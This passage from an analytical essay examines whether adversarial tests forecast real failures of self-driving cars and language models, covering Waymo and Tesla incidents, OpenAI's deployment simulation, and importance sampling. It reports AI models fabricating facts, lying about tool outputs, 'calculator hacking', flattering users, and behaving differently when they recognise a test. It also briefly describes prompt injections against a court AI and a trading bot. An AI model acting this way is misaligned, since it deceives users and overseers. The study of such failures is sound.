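Waymo also had repeated trouble with closed roads. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall over cars that had driven past signs for closed ramps. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of such incidents, and the company issued another recall over closed lanes. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,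 Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo announced a second recall the same day, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer and there was a collision. This may be the Waymo case most like the errors that image tests look for, since hidden objects often cause those errors. But the car responded correctly to the officer at first, so a test with single photographs might not have revealed the problem.

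### Teslas and flashing lights

Between January 2018 and January 2022, 16 Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles on US highways while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flashing emergency lights could have contributed to these crashes.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four publicly available object detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three detectors' scores sometimes fell below 0.4. In two frames from another Tesla recording, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

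The comparison is persuasive because the car and the camera stayed the same while the lights changed. The researchers also measured one set of lights with an optical sensor. The light and the detectors' confidence both rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, which is hard to explain unless the lights caused the swings. But the effect depended on the lights and the surroundings. With blue lights alone, one detector still found the car with at least 0.9 confidence in 90 percent of frames. In a separate test that ran from daylight into darkness, that detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the dark.

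This is a naturalistic finding about a real product's camera, and it fits a known series of crashes. But it can't count as a prediction of those crashes, because Feldman and colleagues designed the experiment to explain them and published it in May 2025, more than three years after the last of the 16. Tesla seems to have been working on a related problem much earlier. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency asked Tesla in October 2021 about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light.

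It's also uncertain how far the lights explain the crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detectors or to videos of the crashes, and they note that the failure of the cars' radar to detect the parked vehicles would still need explaining. NHTSA's list gives only the month and place of each crash, so readers can't tell from it how many happened in the dark. At least one of the struck vehicles was a truck that protects roadworks, not an emergency vehicle.

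Timing is another difficulty, because a car that needed only one clear detection would probably have got it. Where NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for about eight seconds on average. A detector whose confidence rises and falls 1.3 times per second would peak about ten times in that period. Feldman and colleagues found that three standard tracking programs didn't make up for the lost detections. That is somewhat surprising, since tracking did make up for brief gaps for the simulated car in the stop-sign experiments. Only a test of Tesla's own software could show which result applies to its cars.

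NHTSA's investigators concentrated on the drivers. By 2024 they had reviewed 956 crashes initially alleged to involve Autopilot, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The investigators didn't discuss flashing lights in their findings. Many of the frontal crashes didn't involve emergency vehicles, including one in which a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer turning across a highway in Virginia. Flashing lights could still have delayed detection in some crashes, since a crash usually required both the system and the driver to fail.

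NHTSA's selection of crashes also makes the lights look more important than the evidence warrants. The agency removed one crash from its list because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. A list that excludes such crashes can't show that lights make a crash more likely. For that, researchers would need to know how often Teslas passed parked vehicles safely, with and without flashing lights.

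Feldman and colleagues' finding can still predict later crashes. If it applies to cars in use, vehicles with flashing lights should be over-represented in night-time crashes after May 2025, especially in crashes involving cars whose detectors react strongly to the lights. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights, so this prediction is worth testing.

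### Six failures compared

The table summarizes the six failures. Its last column includes published tests and earlier failures after deployment, because the company could have learned of the risk from either.

| Failure | Input | Immediate cause, where known | Hostile intent | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas hit emergency and maintenance vehicles, 2018–2022 | Stopped vehicles on highways, often at crash scenes | Inattentive drivers, and a system that reacted too late or not at all | None reported | Earlier crashes in the series; *PaniCar* came afterwards |
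| Waymo cars passed school buses, autumn 2025 | A bus with its stop signals on | Software that put not blocking the bus ahead of waiting | None reported | No published test cited; the fault came with a new release |
| A Waymo car passed a school bus, January 2026 | The same | A remote worker's wrong answer | None reported | The incidents of the previous autumn |
| A Waymo car entered floodwater, April 2026 | A flooded road with a 40 mph limit | The car slowed but didn't stop after detecting the water | None reported | No published test cited |
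| Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Construction zones and closed ramps | Not established | None reported | An earlier recall over construction zones |
| A Waymo car collided at a hand-directed intersection, by November 2026 | An officer whom something temporarily obstructed | Not fully established | None reported | No published test cited |

All six failures began with ordinary inputs, but this is weak support for naturalistic tests. Almost everything a car encounters is ordinary, so most failures would start that way even if naturalistic tests predicted none of them. In at least three of the cases, the immediate cause wasn't a mislabeled object, so testing on a better set of hard photographs probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

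Earlier failures were often a better warning. Without running any test, someone could have correctly predicted that Waymo's cars would keep passing school buses and entering construction zones. But past failures don't help predict a new kind of failure, and a deliberate search might have helped with the flooded road. A tester could have driven a car towards water in a closed area and checked whether it stopped.

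### What real attackers do

Computed perturbations matter mostly when someone wants a system to fail, so accidents are not a fair test of whether these perturbations predict harm. Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which someone would have a motive to use it. They accepted that researchers should also consider future threats, but wanted them to favour situations that resemble real ones.

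Real attackers work under different conditions from most researchers. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that they have to get past a whole system instead of a single model, usually without access to its internals. They also don't need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind if a person can see that the picture has been altered.

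In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities examined the gap between research and practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. Attackers can much more easily make simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. Both later papers rely on Apruzzese's group, so they don't independently confirm its finding.

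An attacker may also find a similar input without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how someone could change a file at random, keep whichever version works best, and repeat. This would probably take more attempts than using the gradient, but could produce much the same kind of file. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is therefore only indirect evidence about the inputs they use.

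The AI Incident Database contains reports of attacks that used simpler methods. In one entry from 2026, someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently to manipulate an AI system that would read it. In another, someone used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. Anyone could have written these messages without computation. On the available evidence, tests with ordinary language resemble reported attacks on language systems more closely than tests with computed noise do. But researchers have made computed patterns work on commercial cars, so such attacks are possible even though no criminal case has been confirmed.

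### What can we infer from the records?

An absence of recorded attacks is informative only if someone would have noticed them. Suppose that attackers carried out $u$ attacks of one kind, and that investigators would have recognised each with probability $q$. If the attacks are independent, the chance that the records contain none is

$$(1-q)^u.$$

If investigators recognised 1 percent of attacks, an invented value for $q$, the chance that 50 attacks would leave no confirmed case would be 61 percent. If they recognised half, the chance would be practically zero. The rate for faint noise in an image file is probably near 1 percent, because a person who looks at the file sees an ordinary picture. The rate for a sticker on a road sign is closer to half, since the sticker usually stays there after a crash. The lack of confirmed attacks is therefore better evidence about printed patterns on roads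 than about altered files.

Visibility also affects which accidental failures enter the records. The school bus in the January incident carried cameras that photograph vehicles when they fail to stop. An equally serious robotaxi error that no camera captures may leave no public record. Complaints have a similar weakness. Reports of Teslas slowing suddenly with no obstacle ahead fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with 3 so far in 2026, and NHTSA then closed its investigation. The failure probably became rarer, but the count would also fall if owners grew used to it and stopped complaining.

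Even a complete list of failures can't give a failure rate without a record of successful uses. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault. That would be one citation per 100 encounters if its cars met 1,200 stopped school buses during those weeks, or one per 10,000 if they met 120,000. The recall report doesn't give the number of encounters, though Waymo presumably has the data to estimate it.

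Hindsight can make a test look more predictive than it was. Researchers have published so many ways to make models fail that it is easy to find a loose match for almost any accident. If there were 200 published findings, and each independently had a 2 percent chance of roughly resembling a given accident, the chance that at least one did would be about 98 percent, even if none of them helped to predict accidents. A collision with an officer could seem to confirm tests of hidden objects, unusual gestures or reflective clothing, depending on which detail one picks afterwards.

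Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing exactly which failures they expect, and what would count as a match, before they look at new crash reports. They would need to count both the predicted failures that appeared and those that didn't, and compare the result with a forecast based only on earlier crashes. NHTSA's regular data releases would suit this test, at least where companies have not kept the descriptions confidential.

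## Do adversarially chosen prompts forecast how language models misbehave after release?

In its study of GPT-5.4, a model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI compared forecasts of misbehavior with what happened in real use. One set of forecasts came from Challenging Prompts, a collection of real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are naturalistic adversarial findings in text, so the accuracy of their forecasts is unusually direct evidence on whether such findings predict failures.

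### How OpenAI made its forecasts

Williams and colleagues call their main method *deployment simulation*. They randomly sampled messages that users had sent to the previous model, GPT-5.2, from conversations that software had stripped of identifying details. They then gave GPT-5.4 each conversation up to and including the sampled message and had it write the next reply. For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 for a joke about a colleague and then for a crueller one, GPT-5.4 would receive both requests and the first joke, and would reply to the second request.

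An automated audit then searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. For 20 known kinds, the researchers gave graders, which were other language models, fixed instructions for deciding whether a reply counted. Eleven of these kinds were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. The forecast was the share of simulated replies that the graders flagged. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

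They compared the simulation's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts and with a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rates. Challenging Prompts covered nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content and none of the misaligned behaviour.

Results on Challenging Prompts need converting before they can forecast a rate. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21 percent of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 63 of every 100,000 real replies, a rate more than 300 times lower. For each category, the researchers therefore fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

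$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta.$$

Here $x$ is the share of Challenging Prompts that drew an unsafe reply, and $q$ is the rate in real use. The fit estimates two unknowns, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from only three points, so an odd result for one model can change the forecast a lot. The simulation doesn't need this conversion because each kind of conversation appears in it about as often as in real use.

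### Which way will the rate move?

A developer may mainly want to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the old one. Williams and colleagues tested whether the two methods could predict this for three successive releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Across the nine categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent), which is close to chance.

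Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category. Those prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the four models, so they indicated no change each time, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation got the direction right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. If smaller changes are also counted, the scores are 17 out of 24 for the simulation and 16 for Challenging Prompts. The simulation's advantage on direction therefore comes largely from one category in which the adversarial prompts had stopped working.

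The prompts still have a weakness, because newer models can learn to handle the ones that older models failed on while failing on others. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist replies became more than five times as common in real use, from a very low level, while the test score stayed at zero. Filtered photographs had a similar problem, since a model's score on them depended heavily on how it compared with the model used for filtering.

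### How often will it happen?

The next table shows the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the nine shared categories, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
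| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was closer than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. A test on the average difference gave p = 0.047, so two equally good methods would produce a gap this large in the simulation's favour about 5 percent of the time.

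That number warrants caution because Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts twice. The forecasts they registered before the release gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic, and the new forecasts gave p = 0.006. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it raised the value to 0.047. They say the result isn't confirmatory.

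The comparison with GPT-5.2's rates matters more for whether adversarial findings predict failures. For this release, a developer would have made better forecasts overall by assuming that those rates would stay the same than by using Challenging Prompts. The old rates were closer to the rates seen after release in five of the nine categories. They also scored better in total on the study's own scoring rule, mainly because Challenging Prompts led to forecasts that were far too low for non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism.

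### Why "no change" was hard to beat

The simulation didn't clearly beat the assumption of no change either. To score a forecast $p$ when the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ real replies, Williams and colleagues calculated

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big).$$

The score is lowest when $p$ equals the observed rate, and it heavily penalises forecasting that something will be very rare when it turns out to be fairly common. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

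Three categories largely determined this average. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, forecasting 198 replies per 100,000 when the rate rose from 65 to 207. For fabricated facts it forecast 127, which was much further from the new rate of 322 than the old rate of 268 was. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate, 11.0, was much closer. In the other 17 categories, the two methods' gains and losses almost cancelled out.

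OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of them, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. These changes matter most to a release decision, but selecting them guarantees that a forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

A high correlation can also make the forecasts look better than they are. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that is because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, calculations from the published rates show that the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, and the old rates do so at about 0.87.

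To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own real use. Because the model and the conversations now matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was software that differed from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed it.

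Even real prompts can therefore give misleading rates when the software around the model is different. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in ordinary tests. The researchers sent identical prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chatbot's web page and through the API, which programmers and most testers use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, although the researchers could match each chatbot to an API model only approximately.

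There is better evidence that the simulation can find new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in these releases. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found it. However, this is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. If the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times, this suggests that no new kind occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says these simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

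### What the comparison isolates

Both sets of prompts are natural in content and arrangement, and they differ mainly in how they were selected. The results therefore suggest that natural prompts become much less useful for forecasting failure rates when someone picks them for the failures they cause. They don't show whether natural prompts forecast better or worse than artificial ones.

The comparison is imperfect because the simulated prompts were also more representative of recent use. Forecasts from the adversarial prompts relied on the fitted line, which may have caused part of their error. A larger collection of Challenging Prompts, or results from more releases, might have produced better forecasts.

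In text, the nearest equivalent to the panda's noise is a typing error. A tester can create typing errors by swapping letters at random or by searching for a swap that changes a model's answer. People's own errors depend on their keyboard, haste and spelling, so a model may handle them differently. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) tried to make attacks on text classifiers more natural. They identified the words that most influenced a classifier, then had a language model write new text from them. They say the classifier's resulting errors could plausibly occur in use, but this doesn't show how often they would. A deployment simulation already contains users' typing errors at roughly their natural rate, so the failure rate it measures includes their effect, but it can't show how many of the failures they cause.

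The results have other limits. All the models came from one company, whose own staff ran the study, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the researchers left out business accounts, programmers' use through the API and conversations with attached files. Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but a forecast could match the later count perfectly even if the grader missed half of all harassment.

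Rates also varied from week to week for the same model. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated its standing instructions to the models during those weeks. A forecast that is accurate for one two-week period may therefore be wrong for the next, whatever prompts it uses.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

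A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as people in experiments may when they guess what the researchers expect. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that this *evaluation awareness* has influenced the results of alignment tests, and that signs of it increased while OpenAI trained its o3 model.

To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 full transcripts of earlier GPT-5.2 sessions and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios meant to elicit scheming. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style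 questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py, seem to have made most of them recognisable. Many of the real conversations that the copy mislabelled as tests involved schoolwork or users informally trying out the model.

A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works. In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test. It did so in 0.018 percent of real conversations. In most of the test samples it didn't mention any suspicion, though it may have noticed without writing it down.

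These figures are a good reason to distrust rates from invented scenarios, but they don't explain why Challenging Prompts forecast poorly, because those prompts came from real users and weren't among the tests in this comparison. OpenAI notes that its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. A prompt can therefore look ordinary to a model and still belong to a set that badly misrepresents how often the model fails.

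### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Most researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) created a public alternative, WildChat, by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. The dataset contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but hardly enough to choose a model by. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect misaligned behaviour.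 Without it, the average error in the misaligned behaviour categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations were with much older models. But across six categories related to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), forecast errors were overall about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges, and 3 percent of the sampled conversations contain only a greeting. These conversations reflect natural chatbot use in 2023, but they no longer represent what people ask models to do.

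The same study contains a surprising result in favour of artificial tests. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to measure how often each model's replies were misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way.

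This suggests that an adversarial test can rank models much as ordinary conversations do, even if its prompts and their frequencies aren't natural. But Sheahan and Carroll caution that both scores may mostly reflect a general level of quality, as ordinary accuracy did for image classifiers. They also couldn't check either ranking against real use of the other companies' models. And ranking eleven varied models on their overall behaviour is probably easier than predicting how one kind of misbehaviour will change from one release to the next, which Challenging Prompts did poorly.

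### Short bias tests and longer answers

Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that contrived tests can rank models badly. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, studied what they call trick tests of gender bias, which look at a single word of a model's output. One such test gives a model the words "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For each occupation $o$, let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the probabilities of a male and a female word, scaled so that they add up to 1. The model's distance from neutrality, averaged over $O$ occupations, is then

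$$\frac{1}{O}\sum_o\left|p_o^m-p_o^f\right|.$$

A score of 0 means that the two are equally likely for every occupation. The researchers applied the same formula to longer texts that people might request, using the share of texts with mostly male or mostly female pronouns. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short exercises for English learners.

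The trick tests had no significant correlation with the results on longer texts, and they identified the least biased model no more often than chance. For example, an earlier version of the study, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three trick tests, but in only two of the nine comparisons on longer texts, which applied three measures to each of three tasks. A model chosen at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average.

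However, a model's results on one realistic task didn't reliably predict its results on another either. For example, a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories didn't reliably write balanced language exercises. A developer therefore can't replace the trick test with a single natural task and expect it to represent the rest. The study is also small, with seven models in the earlier version, and it doesn't measure bias in actual use because the researchers wrote the requests themselves.

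### When people have to use the answer

Chatbots often give advice that someone then has to act on, and a test of the model alone leaves out that step. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

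When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and were worse at naming conditions.

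The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

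Standard tests didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did in each scenario. The researchers then replaced the people with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the people had, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right action either every time or never. Their performance in a scenario was only weakly related to how well people chose an action, and unrelated to how well people named conditions.

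The participants were acting out a scenario, so their results may differ from those of real patients. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the study suggests that deployment simulation has a gap too. OpenAI's method uses users' real messages, including their omissions, but stops after the model's next reply, so it would count a correct reply as a success even if the user misunderstood it.

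Simulated people can be more useful when the task is narrow. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested a customer-service agent that handled questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. They compared 250 conversations with synthetic customers and 1,000 with real ones for four versions that the bank had already deployed. The versions' average scores on five kinds of failure correlated highly between the synthetic and real conversations. This is encouraging evidence that simulation can rank versions, but four is a very small sample, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Delivery questions also vary much less than medical complaints, and the bank could give the simulator examples of earlier conversations, whereas Bean and colleagues' simulated patients had only the written scenario.

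### The failure that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, scores on prepared tests generally looked good and the small number of real users given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

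The trial had natural prompts, the real product and real people, so by most standards it was far more realistic than an adversarial test. It failed because OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and usage, none of which distinguishes a helpful answer from a flattering one. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. The trial's results therefore depended partly on ratings that the model had been trained to raise. None of the tests prepared for the release measured sycophancy.

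The only warning came from experts who talked to the model and noticed something they hadn't set out to measure. Their method was closer to a search for naturalistic failures than to the user trial. It didn't measure how often failures occurred, and some of the experts were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy, but it did detect a problem that the larger, more representative trial missed.

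Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes finding unexpected failures after release by studying how users respond to a model. This should work well when a model annoys people or gets their task wrong. It seems less likely to catch flattery, because many users will thank the model for it. OpenAI's 20 categories for GPT-5.4 include emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, but not sycophancy in general. Even if a deployment simulation reproduced every flattering reply, it would not forecast the problem unless the audit, or a person reading the replies, flagged the flattery as a fault.

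## Can a search for failures be turned into an estimate of their frequency?

OpenAI's adversarial prompts were poor predictors of failure rates, at least partly because OpenAI had selected them for the failures they caused. Testers can still estimate a failure rate from a deliberate search if they know how often each input occurs in use and how often their search selects it. Engineers have used this technique, called *importance sampling*, to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic with less than a thousandth of the usual number of tests. It is much harder to apply to photographs and prompts, because testers seldom know how often each kind occurs.

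### Weighting each failure

Write $p(x)$ for the use distribution, called $Op(x)$ earlier, and $q(x)$ for the probability that a tester picks $x$. With $I(x)$ again marking the failures, the earlier formula for the failure rate becomes

$$\lambda=\sum_x I(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged, but the right-hand side is now an average over the inputs that the tester picks. After $n$ tests, the estimate is

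$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If a tester picks an input 5,000 times as often as users supply it, each failure on that input counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Without this weighting, the estimate is only the share of tests that failed, which depends on how well the tester searched.

The formula also requires $q(x)$ to be above zero for every input that can occur in use and cause a failure. If the search can never pick some of these inputs, no weighting can make up for the failures it misses. A very small $q(x)$ can give a single failure enough weight to dominate the estimate, so two runs of the same test may produce very different estimates.

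Few adversarial searches record $q$. Casper and colleagues kept the ten most harmful of about 265,000 patches and had no reason to calculate each patch's chance of being selected. Williams and colleagues avoided the problem in their deployment simulation by sampling from recent use, which makes every weight 1, but such sampling misses very rare failures.

### A floor without a ceiling

Suppose a postal company tests its classifier on 1,000 real photographs. It draws 500 at random from photographs of an envelope beside a cat, and the other 500 at random from ordinary photographs. The cat scene makes up 1 in 10,000 of the photographs the classifier receives in use. The classifier gets 200 of the cat photographs wrong and all of the ordinary ones right.

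The classifier failed in 20 percent of the tests. But each cat photograph has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the 200 failures contribute

$$\frac{200\times 0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.00004$$

to the failure rate, which is 4 errors per 100,000 photographs.

The classifier made no errors on the 500 ordinary photographs, so they add nothing to the estimate, but this is weak evidence that it never fails on such photographs. If its true error rate on them were $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in 500 would be $(1-r)^{500}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when $r$ is about 0.006, so the 95 percent upper bound on $r$ is about 0.006, which is 150 times the contribution from the cats. A single error among the 500 would have added about 0.002 to the estimate, 50 times as much as all 200 cat errors together.

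A confirmed finding therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate but no upper bound. The company knows that its classifier makes at least about 4 errors per 100,000 photographs, but it could be making 600. Testing another 5,000 photographs of cats would make the lower bound more precise but would not change the upper bound. To lower the upper bound for ordinary photographs to 4 errors per 100,000, the company would need to test about 75,000 of them without finding an error.

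Even the lower bound depends on how the company chose the cats it tested. If it picked the ones most likely to confuse the classifier, as an adversarial search does, the 40 percent error rate would be too high for cats in general, and the true failure rate could be below the bound.

An upper bound on the failure rate requires evidence about everything users might send. Zhao and colleagues tried to provide it by dividing the whole range of inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimated how often an input would fall there and how often the classifier would get it wrong. They multiplied the two estimates, then added the results across all cells to estimate the overall failure rate. Because they also tracked the uncertainty in both estimates, they could calculate an upper bound on that rate.

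They demonstrated this on a toy problem in which each input was a point in a square, described by two numbers, and needed 62,500 cells. Adding a third number would require more than 15 million cells of the same width, and a colour photograph of typical size for a classifier contains over 150,000 numbers. They also assumed that the classifier's own majority answer was correct in cells that contained no data, so the ceiling depends on an assumption that the data could not check.

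### Adversarial traffic

Importance sampling has had its clearest success in tests of self-driving cars. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite an estimate that a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that it is as safe as human drivers. They tried to shorten the test by making simulated traffic slightly more dangerous and then correcting for the change.

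They estimated $p$ from recordings of real drivers in two University of Michigan programmes, keeping only fast highway driving on dry roads in daylight. For each situation, such as following another car at 30 metres, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Simulated cars made these manoeuvres with the same frequencies, and their speeds and distances closely matched the recorded ones.

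To decide which manoeuvres to make more common, the researchers calculated a score for every manoeuvre $u$ open to each nearby car:

$$V(u)=P(u)\times P(\text{crash}\mid u).$$

Here $P(u)$ is how often drivers make the manoeuvre in that situation, and the other factor is the probability that it leads to a crash with the car under test. The score is zero if no driver makes the manoeuvre or if it endangers nobody. The researchers treated the tested car's software as unknown, so they estimated the crash probabilities from standard models of driving.

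At each dangerous moment, the simulation altered the behaviour of only the car with the highest total score, $C$. It drew that car's next manoeuvre from a mixture:

$$q(u)=\varepsilon P(u)+(1-\varepsilon)\frac{V(u)}{C}.$$

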